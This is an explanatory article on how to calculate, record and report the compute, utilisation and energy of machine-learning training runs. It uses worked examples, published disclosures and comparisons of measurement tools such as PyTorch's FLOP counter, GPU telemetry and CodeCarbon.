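# Measurement tools and reporting guidelines for machine-learning training runs

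## What outside monitors need to know about a training run

A training run is one continuous effort to fit a machine-learning model to data, including restarts after failures. These runs produce the language models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. The largest runs take weeks or months and use tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. The developer holds the records of how much computation the run used, what data went in and how good the resulting model is. Monitors, meaning the research institutes, academics and regulators who follow AI progress from outside the developers, mostly work from estimates. Anthropic, which makes Claude, acknowledged in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, that "the world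 can't see what's going on inside AI labs". Measurement tools and reporting guidelines for training runs are meant to give outsiders a better view.

### From data to a finished model

Developers first collect text and other material, much of it from the internet. They remove duplicates and harmful content, then convert the rest into a form the model can process. For text, they use tokens, which are words or pieces of words that the software represents as numbers.

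The model is a very large mathematical function, today nearly always a type of neural network called a transformer. Training changes the model's behaviour by adjusting its parameters (also called weights), the numbers that set how strongly the network's nodes affect one another.

In the example run, which is invented, a research group trains a model with 32 billion parameters on 6 trillion tokens, using 1,024 chips for 33 days. At each step, the software passes a batch of text through the model, which outputs a probability for each possible next token at every position. The software compares those probabilities with the actual next tokens. It then calculates which way to adjust each parameter to make the correct tokens more probable, adjusts each one slightly, and goes on to the next batch.

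The size of the model's errors is the loss. If pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came i-th, the loss over N tokens is

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N).

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in eight would have a loss of ln 8, about 2.08. Perplexity is e to the power of the loss. Here it is 8, meaning the model does as well as choosing at random among eight equally likely tokens. Pretraining loss is the loss on text the model has not seen, and lower is better.

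Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, under a stated rule for which operations count. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. It is often confused with FLOP/s, which measures speed in operations per second. The 2023 article *Please Report Your Compute* put the Perceptron, a neural network from 1958, at 7 × 10⁵ FLOP and estimated up to 3 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, almost 20 orders of magnitude more.

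In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns to predict a large body of text. The result is called a base model. Developers then make it more useful through post-training, which may involve further training on chosen examples or reinforcement learning, in which software rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. They test the finished model's abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Most benchmarks stop separating strong models from weak ones within months or years, because every new model scores near the top. To address this, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical method that places many benchmarks and models on one scale. A model's score on such a scale is called a capability index.

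A monitor who sees only a model's pretraining loss can miss improvements in its benchmark scores. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index, according to *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Radar Digital's news summary of Kaplan's data.

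### Who is watching, and what they ask

Outside monitors include non-profits, research institutes and governments. METR, a non-profit, tests what AI models can do. Its researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Epoch AI, a research institute, keeps a public database of models with estimates of their training compute. Governments became monitors when they began to tie legal duties to FLOP counts. The European Union's AI Act, for example, places extra requirements on a class of models that includes those trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models will exceed that threshold by the end of 2028.

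Outside monitors want to know, among other things, how fast training compute is growing. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has recently grown only 2.5× a year. If both rates held, the largest runs would use a larger share of the world's new chips every year, which can't continue indefinitely, so monitors want to detect any change in the growth of training compute early. To do that, they need figures for individual runs, which leading developers rarely publish.

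Outside estimates of training compute can be well off. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said that outsiders had generally overestimated the figure, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). A model at that limit would have used little more than three times the compute that outsiders had estimated for GPT-4 three years earlier. The disclosure does not refute Epoch AI's trend, which follows the largest runs, but it shows how little outsiders could say about where Claude stood relative to that trend. Anthropic had made an earlier correction privately. Willison (2025) includes a note by a writer whom the company contacted, after an article had appeared, to explain that Claude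 3.7 Sonnet would not count as a 10²⁶ FLOP model.

A company's accounts are a poor substitute for figures on its training runs. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You of Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in 2023. Such spending also covers experiments and serving customers, and is easily compatible with runs of under 10²⁶ FLOP.

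Monitors also want to know how much progress comes from scale and how much from better methods. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) examines this question using 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It relates each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to its training compute, release period and developer. It concludes that higher compute explains 80–90% of the differences in performance at the frontier.

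For large proprietary models, Mertens and colleagues had to take parameter and token counts from a third-party website of estimates, and their compute figure for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is 10²⁷·⁶ FLOP. In their statistical model, a tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds of a correct answer. The log-odds rose by 2.5 between Llama 2 70B, the best model at the start of their period, and GPT-4.5, the best at the end. They attributed 2.9 to scale, more than the whole gain, and found GPT-4.5 unusually inefficient, at −1.3. If GPT-4.5 actually took a tenth of the estimated compute and the slope stayed the same, the contribution of scale would fall to 2.1, and more than half of the apparent inefficiency would be an error in the compute estimate. Scale remained the dominant driver when they repeated the analysis without the models whose figures came from that website, but the exact split between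 scale and other factors for the best models is less certain.

Gains from better algorithms may be hard to separate from gains from more compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of its estimated efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 to the move from an older network design to the transformer and a better balance between model size and quantity of data. Both changes help more as compute grows, so a study that tracks efficiency only by calendar year can attribute gains to new ideas when they came largely from more compute. McCandlish says that many recent gains came from better algorithms. The two views need not conflict, because the MIT data stop in early 2025 and leave out reasoning models, which use extra compute to work through a problem before answering. But outsiders cannot check McCandlish's claim without Anthropic's numbers.

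Monitors also need to know who can train the largest models, which depends on who owns the chips and how much compute a frontier model needs. Chip ownership suggests that many organisations could, since Epoch AI judged in May 2026 that the best-resourced frontier developers together probably held less than half of the world's AI compute. About 30,000 chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, running at 40% utilisation (the share of peak speed used by the model's necessary operations), would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in a little over three months. That is about 2% of the largest data centre Epoch AI knows of. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) infers that international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters may already cover too few of them.

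### The 2023 appeal

Researchers at Epoch AI had anticipated this problem in *Please Report Your Compute*, an opinion article in the computer science magazine *Communications of the ACM*. They pointed out that papers left out training compute, even though research on scaling suggested it was among the best predictors of a model's performance and large companies were already setting budgets by it. They checked the papers that had won awards or honourable mentions at three major conferences, ICLR 2021, AAAI-21 and NeurIPS 2021, and found that none stated its compute unambiguously, for example as a number of FLOP. NeurIPS encouraged authors to report compute but typically required only a description of the hardware and training setup.

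That count covers prize-winning conference papers from 2021, which are not a representative sample of frontier training runs and were written before governments based legal duties on a FLOP figure. It therefore doesn't show how often groups report training compute today, though some do. *Thomson* (2026), which describes a family of language models, breaks down compute by training stage using the EU's method and gives a total of about 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP for the larger model.

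The reasons behind the appeal hold up better than the count, though some hold up better than others. Some are scientific, since researchers need to know how much compute an experiment requires before they can repeat it, and whether one model had more compute than another when they compare the two. Epoch AI's summary of the article stressed that consistent reporting would help separate the contribution of scale from that of new algorithms. The article also argued that published figures would show how few groups could still afford competitive models. With enough figures, researchers could relate compute to performance and extrapolate to warn of new capabilities and risks.

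The regulatory reason for reporting compute has held up less well. The article called compute "a legible lever" for regulation and suggested special reviews for models above a set budget. But if methods improve quickly, a fixed FLOP threshold corresponds to a different level of capability each year. McCandlish now says that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP on its own could miss some capable models, and Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ since June 2026. This is a reason not to use compute as the only trigger for regulation, but it is hardly a reason to stop reporting it, since outsiders can't tell that a threshold has become outdated unless developers report both compute and capability.

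The article asked researchers to report the total FLOP of the final training run, not just the training time and hardware. It also asked them to name the number format, because a chip's peak speed varies with the precision of its arithmetic. It asked the makers of training frameworks, the software libraries such as PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX used to write training code, to consider building in automatic and consistent measurement. In the writers' experience, the profilers of the day, programs that measure a computation as it runs, sometimes counted too much or too little.

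CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, also argued for a shared standard for tracking compute, with a focus on management and oversight. Companies follow shared accounting principles, so an investor can compare one firm with another. Compute has no such standard, and sometimes even the divisions of one large company cannot compare their usage. CSET expected a standard to help small firms that lack tracking systems, make environmental costs easier to measure, show how computing resources are distributed, and let organisations match their safeguards to the scale of a model. It called on the standards bodies NIST, ISO and IEEE to convene the companies that already track compute internally.

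Compute is a little less comparable to money than it seems, since a low-precision operation and a high-precision one are not interchangeable in the way two dollars are. Still, CSET observed that many large companies already log compute by project, which is relevant to everything monitors ask for, although those companies lack shared definitions.

### A tool, a rule and a template

Calls for better reporting often conflate three things that different people have to build: measurement tools, counting rules and reporting templates. A measurement tool produces a quantity. For example, a run logger is software that records a run's settings, hardware use and results during training. A counting rule specifies whether the total includes work such as abandoned attempts or post-training. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, warn that ambiguity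 about what to count could open loopholes in laws that depend on compute thresholds. A reporting template specifies which facts a group must state and in what units, and a completed template is a run report. The main text of *Please Report Your Compute* asked for a tool, one footnote set a counting rule (the final run only, with earlier experiments as a more rigorous extra), and another footnote specified the number format, which is one line of a template.

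In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of its models had used "less than 10²⁶ FLOP", but it did not name the models or make clear whether the figure covered post-training. McCandlish later added on social media that it did cover post-training, as backslashN relates. A commenter under the same post pointed out that Anthropic's strongest models could have used more, and guessed which of the others fell below the threshold. A template with a field for the model's name would have made that guess unnecessary.

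A compute total also depends on how utilisation is estimated. For the larger Thomson model, the developers used utilisation measured while training a smaller one, which gave a total about 2.2 times as high as a uniform assumption of 30% would have. A difference of that size would move a model from 6 × 10²⁵ to 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, past the threshold Anthropic had chosen for its announcement.

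## Calculating the compute of a training run

Thomson's developers needed a figure for utilisation because they worked from their chips. A research group can instead count operations from the model and its data, which doesn't require a utilisation figure. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to the figures in the institute's model database, favours counting operations where possible, since a calculation from chips usually requires guessing the utilisation. A group with both sets of facts can do both calculations and compare the results.

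### Counting operations

Nearly all the arithmetic in a transformer is multiplication and addition. In the forward pass, which produces the model's prediction, the software multiplies each parameter by an incoming value and adds the result to a running total. This takes 2 FLOP per parameter for each token.

In the backward pass, the software works through the layers in reverse to find out how to change the parameters. At each layer it calculates how the loss depends on that layer's parameters, which it needs for the adjustment, and how the loss depends on the layer's inputs, which it needs to continue to the layer before. Each calculation costs about as much as the forward pass through the same layer, as Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains, so the backward pass takes about 4 FLOP per parameter. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning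 Language Models* (2026) uses the same ratio of two to one. The adjustment itself adds almost nothing, because the software makes it once per batch and a batch can hold millions of tokens. The total is therefore

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens the model processes. For the example run this gives 6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (6 × 10¹²) = 1.15 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

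The number of parameters alone is a poor guide to compute. *UberWeb* (2026), which applies the formula to a list of open models, puts Qwen3-8B at 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That model has a quarter of the example model's parameters but used 50% more compute because it trained on 36 trillion tokens.

The formula assumes a dense model, in which every parameter is used for every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides much of the network into parallel parts, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection, 2026) describes one such model. Beam has 501.3 billion parameters, but most of its layers contain 256 experts and use 8 for each token, so only 23.4 billion parameters are active for any one token. N has to be the number of active parameters. With 23.8 trillion tokens, Beam's pretraining comes to 3.34 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using the total number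 of parameters would give 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 21 times too high and well past the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵.

A smaller adjustment concerns the input embedding, the table that stores a list of numbers for each token. Reflection leaves this table out when it calculates utilisation, because looking up a token takes no multiplication. In Beam, the table holds about 0.8 billion parameters, or 3% of the active total. The share is larger in small models with large vocabularies.

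D is the number of tokens the model processes, including repeats. Beam's data contained 13.7 trillion distinct tokens, and the model processed some sources more than twice. Counting only distinct tokens would underestimate the compute by 42%. Multiplying by the average number of passes, 1.73 for Beam, gives too high a result if the token figure already includes repeats.

The 6ND estimate needs a substantial correction for long contexts. It misses the comparisons between tokens in attention, the part of a transformer that lets each token draw on earlier ones, because those comparisons involve no parameters. Their number grows with the length of text the model reads at once. *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent* (2025) uses a formula that includes a term for them, equal to 12 × layers × width × length for each token, where width is how many numbers represent a token inside the model. Software that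 skips comparisons with later tokens needs about half of that compute.

Suppose the example model has 64 layers and a width of 5,120. Its parameters account for 1.92 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. With the halved term, attention adds 8% to this at a context length of 8,192 tokens and 67% at 65,536. The effect on the total is usually much smaller, because developers tend to keep long texts for a short stage at the end. Many models also limit attention in most of their layers to nearby tokens. Reflection estimates that the omitted attention operations are about 2% of the total for Beam's pretraining.

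### Multiplying chips by time

The other method asks how much arithmetic the hardware could have done and what share of it was useful:

C ≈ chips × peak speed × utilisation × time in seconds.

The example run used 1,024 chips, each with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, the figure for NVIDIA's H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilisation for 33 days (2.85 million seconds), the chips performed 1.155 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Counting operations gave 1.152 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

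No large run gets near 100% utilisation, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as the typical range for large runs. A monitor who knew everything about the example run except its utilisation would therefore estimate 0.87 to 1.44 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI's database would still class this estimate as "Confident", which means a 90% chance of being within a factor of three of the true value.

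The typical range can mislead, though. Beam averaged 18%, and a monitor who assumed 40% would have more than doubled its compute.

**Number formats.** Halving the bits a chip uses for each number roughly doubles its peak speed, and manufacturers list a separate peak for each format. Some listed speeds assume sparsity, a mode in which the chip skips a fixed share of the values, but Epoch AI considers these irrelevant to training. Where developers do not name the format, Epoch AI suggests assuming 32-bit for work before 2019 and 16-bit for large models that companies trained later. MedBERT, a medical language model, trained for a week on a single chip, but its compute is uncertain by a factor of four because its developers named neither the format nor the type of processing core.

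Counting operations avoids this problem because 6ND is the same in any number format. Epoch AI counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 32-bit one.

**Recomputed operations.** The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass. These take up a lot of memory, so software can discard them and recalculate them when needed. If it does this for the whole network, the chips perform a second forward pass and execute 8 FLOP per parameter instead of 6. Model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) counts only the 6 that the model requires, while hardware FLOPs utilisation (HFU) counts all 8, so a run with an MFU of 40% would have an HFU of 53%. "Utilisation" here always means MFU. The counting rule determines whether a compute total includes recomputation, but anyone who multiplies by a utilisation figure needs to know whether it is MFU or HFU.

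A group's utilization figure also depends on which peak speed it divides by. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering dangerous material out of training data, reports a measured speed of 5.58 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s on each H100. It gives this as 56% of NVIDIA's stated peak and as 70% of a lower speed that the chip can reach in practice. Multiplying NVIDIA's peak by the 70% figure would overstate the compute by about a quarter.

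Chips carry out a multiplication and the addition that follows it as a single instruction, called a multiply-add. Manufacturers count a multiply-add as two operations when they state peak speeds, and so do Epoch AI and the 6ND formula. Some profilers count it as one, so a group that relies on such a profiler will report half its actual compute.

For the example run, where the correct answer is 1.15 × 10²⁴ FLOP, these mistakes have the following effects:

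| Mistake | Result (FLOP) | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Using the 8-bit peak speed for a 16-bit run | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 2 times too high |
| Using a 16-bit peak that assumes sparsity | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 2 times too high |
| Using HFU (53%) in place of MFU (40%) | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | a third too high |
| Counting a multiply-add as one operation | 5.8 × 10²³ | half the correct figure |

Researchers can also overestimate compute by counting the backward pass twice. The coefficients in *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent* appear to include it already, since they come to about 6 operations per parameter. The paper then multiplies them by four for training, which would make its training compute four times too high.

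### Comparing the two methods on real runs

The close agreement in the example run is weak evidence that the compute figure is right, because the two estimates are not fully independent. Groups usually calculate utilisation by multiplying 6N by the number of tokens each chip processes per second, then dividing by the peak speed. Multiplying that utilisation by the same peak speed gives 6N times the token rate again. In the example run, 40% utilisation means that each chip processed about 2,060 tokens a second, and at that rate 1,024 chips process 6 trillion tokens in 33 days. The comparison therefore tests whether the tokens, chips and hours are consistent. It cannot reveal a wrong parameter count, and it reveals a wrong peak speed only if the monitor and the group used different ones. A more independent check needs utilisation from another source, such as software counters.

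Even this limited test is useful on real runs, where the hours are often the least reliable figure. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The larger model is dense, has 32 billion parameters and was trained on H100s in a 16-bit format, much like the example run. The table compares its main pretraining stage with the example run and Beam.

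| | Example run | Olmo 3 32B | Beam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 32 billion | 32 billion | 23.4 billion |
| Tokens processed | 6 trillion | 5.5 trillion | 23.8 trillion |
| **Compute by counting (FLOP)** | 1.15 × 10²⁴ | 1.06 × 10²⁴ | 3.34 × 10²⁴ |
| Chips | 1,024 | 512, then 1,024 | 6,144 |
| Days | 33 | 9.5, then 35 | 21.9 |
| Peak speed per chip (FLOP/s) | 9.89 × 10¹⁴ | 9.89 × 10¹⁴ | 2.25 × 10¹⁵ |
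| Utilisation | 40% | 41% | 18% |
| **Compute by chips, all elapsed time (FLOP)** | 1.16 × 10²⁴ | 1.43 × 10²⁴ | 4.71 × 10²⁴ |
| **Compute by chips, without lost time (FLOP)** | 1.16 × 10²⁴ | 1.14 × 10²⁴ | 3.63 × 10²⁴ |

For Olmo 3, the calculation from chips is at first 35% too high, mostly because it includes lost time. Ettinger and colleagues note that their durations include restarts after crashes and other problems that kept the run below full speed. They also report that each chip processed 1,960 tokens a second. At that rate, 5.5 trillion tokens would take about 32,500 chip-days, but the run took 40,700. The 41% utilization therefore applies to only about four-fifths of the elapsed time.

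Removing the lost time leaves a gap of 8%, which attention probably explains. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, 1,960 tokens a second is only 38% of the chip's peak. Attention adds about 7% to the compute for a model of this shape and sequence length, which brings utilisation to 41%. The developers seem to have included attention in their utilisation figure, whereas 6ND leaves it out.

Reflection published the figures a monitor needs to correct for lost time. It reports that goodput, the share of elapsed time spent on training steps that contributed to the final model, was 77% for Beam's pretraining. The run recovered from interruptions 103 times. A typical restart lost about an hour, because the chips took a while to get back to full speed even after training had resumed. Reflection therefore gives two utilisation figures, 21% in steady operation and 18% on average. The two methods give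 results that differ by about 8% when they use the average utilisation and the goodput. Rounding in the 18% could account for up to a third of that difference.

A monitor who had only the steady 21% utilisation and the 21.9 days would have calculated 5.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 64% above the count. Errors of this kind are nearly always overestimates, because developers tend to quote their best utilisation and the elapsed time includes time lost to crashes.

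### What reinforcement learning adds

In reinforcement learning, unlike in pretraining, the model has to generate the text it trains on, usually by attempting each task several times. Generating an attempt takes one forward pass per token, or 2N FLOPs, and training on it takes the usual 6N per token.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) therefore puts the compute at 8N per token, or 10N if a frozen copy of the earlier model also processes each attempt to keep the new model from drifting too far from the old one. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) adds another 2N when a separate pass recalculates the probability the model assigned to its own attempts. Two groups could thus report the same number of tokens even though one used 50% more compute than the other.

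If the example model went on to generate 200 billion tokens in reinforcement learning and learned from all of them, the 8N rule would give 5.1 × 10²² FLOP, about 4% of its pretraining. But models rarely learn from everything they generate. When all the attempts at a task receive the same score, many methods drop them, because nothing separates the good from the bad. *Divergent Paths* (2026) handles this by counting the two kinds of token separately:

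C ≈ 2N × (tokens in generation) + 6N × (tokens in learning).

In that paper's baseline, generation took 89% of the operations, which implies that the model processed about 24 tokens during generation for each one it learned from. These include tokens the model reads as well as those it writes. A model that uses software tools may read long outputs and return to its earlier work many times. In Beam's reinforcement learning, the model processed more new input than it generated text for much of the run, even though the system reused over 94% of its earlier reading. A report of only the tokens used for learning would omit most of this processing.

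Calculating compute from chip use is much less reliable for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. A model generates text one token at a time, so the chips spend much of their time fetching parameters from memory rather than doing arithmetic. Generation can therefore occupy most of the hardware even when it accounts for a modest share of the FLOP. Ettinger and colleagues used about five times as much computing capacity for generation as for learning with their 32-billion-parameter model, and 14 times as much with their smaller model. Reflection assigned up to 8,576 chips to generation and 1,920 to learning.

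The methods can give very different estimates of the compute used for Beam's reinforcement learning. The main campaign used about 10,500 chips for four weeks. At the 21% utilisation of steady pretraining, that would be 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than three times the compute of pretraining and enough to cross the EU threshold. Reflection also reports that the model made over 100 million attempts. If each attempt involved 100,000 tokens and the model learned from every attempt, the 8N rule would give only 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The assumed length and utilisation could each be wrong by a large factor. Token counts for generation and learning would resolve most of the discrepancy.

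The number of attempts cannot replace the number of operations as a measure of compute. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* compares evolution strategies, which try random changes to the parameters and need no backward pass, with a standard reinforcement learning method. Evolution strategies made 4.7 times as many attempts, but the standard method used 1.2 to 1.3 times as many operations.

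## Recording a run automatically

The token counts missing for Beam's reinforcement learning are easy to record during training. The software handles such numbers at every step and could save them with almost no overhead, whereas a group that reconstructs them months later has to rely on job records and people's memories. The right software could produce a run report automatically during training. Operation counters, run loggers, chip telemetry and energy meters already provide most of the parts, but engineers built them mainly to find bugs and waste.

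### Operation counters

PyTorch's *FlopCounterMode* partly provides the built-in measurement that *Please Report Your Compute* recommended. A programmer switches it on around a section of training code. It intercepts each operation as it runs, reads the sizes of the arrays involved and applies a stored formula, such as 2 × m × k × n for multiplying an m × k matrix by a k × n one. It then reports the total number of floating-point operations, broken down by part of the model and type of operation.

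The counter counts operations as they run, so it should include only the active experts of a mixture-of-experts model, and nobody has to choose the right N. It should also include recomputed operations, which 6ND leaves out.

The counter doesn't have to stay on. Pretraining repeats nearly the same arithmetic at every step, so a group can count the FLOP in one step and multiply by the number of steps, counting again whenever the batch size or context length changes. If the example run used batches of 8 million tokens, one step would take about 1.54 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and 750,000 steps would take about 1.15 × 10²⁴. Counting this way adds a few lines of code and slows a few steps.

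The counter's main weakness is that it usually counts an operation without a formula as zero. This matters most for custom kernels, the hand-written chip programs that many groups use to speed up attention. By default, the counter does not run kernels written in Triton, a common language for them, so the model's output is wrong while the counter is on. Another setting runs these kernels and lists any operations it could not count. A group should publish that list with its total. Even an empty list doesn't guarantee a complete count, since programmers can register their own formulas, including ones that return zero.

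In the best-known test of such tools, *How to Measure FLOP/s for Neural Networks Empirically?* (2021), Hobbhahn trained various models on one NVIDIA P100 chip and calculated utilisation from a profiler's operation count. Most results fell between 30% and 75%, but two models had implausibly low results, below 4%. The most likely explanation was that the profiler miscounted one type of layer, the inverted bottleneck. Hobbhahn also saw signs of overcounting and did not rule out errors in the tests themselves. Hobbhahn had not tested any newer profilers when asked about them later. The results are a good reason to check a profiler against 6ND, but they are weak evidence about tools available in 2026.

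*Different ways of counting PyTorch model FLOPs (library compilation)*, a small comparison on a personal blog, however, found two counts that were close. One library gave 14.38 billion multiply-adds for a forward pass. Doubling this to get FLOP and tripling the result to include the backward pass gives 86.3 billion, close to the figure from PyTorch's counter. Besides counting FLOP, DeepSpeed's *Flops Profiler* times each part of a model and reports its FLOP/s, which helps engineers find the slow parts.

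### Run loggers

MLflow and Weights & Biases are widely used run loggers. They store whatever values the training code passes to them, typically the settings, the loss and the number of tokens processed so far, and they can add hardware readings at regular intervals. They collect the runs in a database with charts, and the data can be exported as tables. Logging takes a few lines of code and has little effect on training speed.

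Neither product standardizes the meaning of a name such as "tokens", so one group may log distinct tokens and another may include repeats. Raw logs can also contain too much to publish. For example, Weights & Biases can save the command that started a run, the code version and any recent changes to the code.

The larger obstacle is the work of connecting every project. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn et al., 2026) describes a review of large computing clusters inside NVIDIA. The company's own tool, OneLogger, collects utilisation figures from training code, but only about 20% of workloads were connected to it, which left the remaining 80% of chip-hours without a utilisation figure. Each codebase needed its own changes, and hundreds of people were using the clusters. A research group with one main codebase has a much easier job.

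### Chip telemetry

Chips have built-in counters that work whether or not the training code logs anything. The most familiar reading, "GPU utilisation", is unsuitable for calculating compute because it measures the share of time the chip is doing anything. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (Enskat and Wiesner, 2026) compared it with MFU in almost 3,000 short training runs on six types of chip. On AMD's MI210, GPU utilisation stayed at 100% while average MFU rose from 1.2% to 44%. On the NVIDIA chips, GPU utilisation was 40–55% at the smallest batch size, where MFU was below 1%.

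Pedersen and colleagues propose a better measure, which they call overall FLOP utilisation (OFU). It uses the tensor cores, the circuits that do a chip's matrix multiplications:

OFU = share of cycles in which the tensor cores are active × (clock speed ÷ maximum clock speed).

NVIDIA's monitoring software already supplies both readings without requiring changes to the training code or measurably slowing the run. Multiplying OFU by peak speed, number of chips and time gives the number of operations the chips executed.

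The researchers first tested OFU on 3,500 matrix multiplications of known size, each repeated for five minutes. OFU was usually 1–2 percentage points too high, because chips pad matrices to fit fixed-size blocks. After they corrected for padding, at least 95% of results in every configuration were within two points of the true figure.

They then compared OFU with the MFU that the training framework reported for 608 real jobs, which used between 8 and 5,888 H100s. The averages were almost identical, at 25.0% and 25.1%, but individual jobs differed by 6.2 percentage points on average, and the correlation was only 0.53. It rose to 0.78 after they excluded 82 jobs for which the framework, Megatron-LM, had used a wrong formula. Agreement was better in the largest jobs, with an average difference below five points in every group with at least 768 chips.

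A second measurement can expose a wrong formula. One job on 288 chips had a reported MFU of 54%, which made it look like one of the most efficient in the company, but its OFU was 26%. The model compressed its data before passing it to the experts, but Megatron-LM calculated the experts' work at full width and overstated the job's FLOP about threefold. A compute total from the same formula would also have been about three times too high.

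Correcting the formula brought MFU down to 18%, which is still well below the OFU of 26%. Either the chips did a lot of work the model did not strictly require, or the new formula was incomplete. This case only partly supports Pedersen and colleagues' conclusion that large gaps consistently came from mistakes in the frameworks.

In another of their cases, a video-generation model had an MFU of 26% and an OFU of 34%. The researchers traced the gap to recomputation, which the framework had not counted, and including it raised the reported figure to 33%. But MFU excludes recomputation by definition, so 26% was the correct MFU. The 33% is an HFU, which is always closer to OFU than MFU is.

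Telemetry has a few practical requirements:

- **Interval.** Software should read the counters at least every 30 seconds, the longest period over which NVIDIA's tensor-core counter averages. At that interval, fluctuations in clock speed added an error of less than 0.22 points over 50 minutes.
- **Clock speed.** The H100's tensor cores have a maximum of 1,830 MHz, although the rest of the processor can reach 1,980 MHz. Dividing by the higher figure makes OFU about 8% too low.
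- **Number format.** OFU is a share of peak speed, which depends on the format. If an H100 did half its operations in 8-bit and half in 16-bit arithmetic, the right peak would be 1.32 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the harmonic mean of the two speeds. The log therefore has to record the formats and how much work used each.

Groups benefit from installing telemetry because it can help them find inefficiencies in their own runs. Engineers on a 256-chip robotics run traced a low OFU to a debugging option that someone had left on. Switching it off raised utilisation 2.5-fold.

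### Energy meters

NVIDIA's data-centre chips keep a running total of the energy they have used. Software can read this total at the start and end of a run through NVML, the company's management library, and subtract. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) prefers this method to NVML's power readings, which are averages over one second and blur short events. The sensor supplies only about ten new values a second, according to *PowerSensor3* (2025), but neither limit matters much over 33 days.

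The choice of software matters more. Many people read power with nvidia-smi, a command-line tool built on NVML. *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (2026) cites research in which nvidia-smi's readings covered only about 25% of running time on recent chips and therefore under-reported energy.

Kocher, Wassermann and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks*, tested both tools during training. They attached a calibrated power meter to a server with four H100s and trained 500 small image models on one of the chips. For single passes through the data, nvidia-smi's correlation with the meter was 0.64. The software was supposed to take ten readings a second, but in 39% of passes it took ten or fewer in total, over an average of 11.8 seconds. In a smaller follow-up, reading NVML directly gave a correlation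 of 0.99. Over complete training runs nvidia-smi also reached 0.99, but a high correlation does not rule out a constant bias, and nvidia-smi fell short by a median of 8.3 watt-hours, when the median run used 67.

CodeCarbon estimates the energy use and carbon emissions of a whole computer. According to its *Methodology*, it measures the energy used by NVIDIA GPUs through NVML and by CPUs through their own energy counters, estimates the energy used by memory, and multiplies the total by the carbon intensity of the local grid to get emissions. It takes a reading every 15 seconds by default, has little overhead and saves its results to a local file.

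Two comparisons with physical meters found CodeCarbon's figures too low. In tests by Kocher and colleagues, they were about 10% too low. In *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption*, Fischer (2025) ran 50 trained models on a workstation, with a camera pointed at a cheap plug-in meter, and found a shortfall of 20–30%. Multiplying running time by the processor's rated power gave errors of up to 40% in either direction. Fischer didn't measure training, so the H100 server result is more relevant here.

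That 10% was partly luck, because two errors largely cancelled out. CodeCarbon left out about 800 watts drawn by power supplies, fans and other parts it does not measure, and it estimated 750 watts for memory that actually drew 12. CodeCarbon has since adopted a more realistic rule for memory, which gives 38 watts for a server with a terabyte. On a server like this one, the new version's total would probably be further from the meter reading than the old version's.

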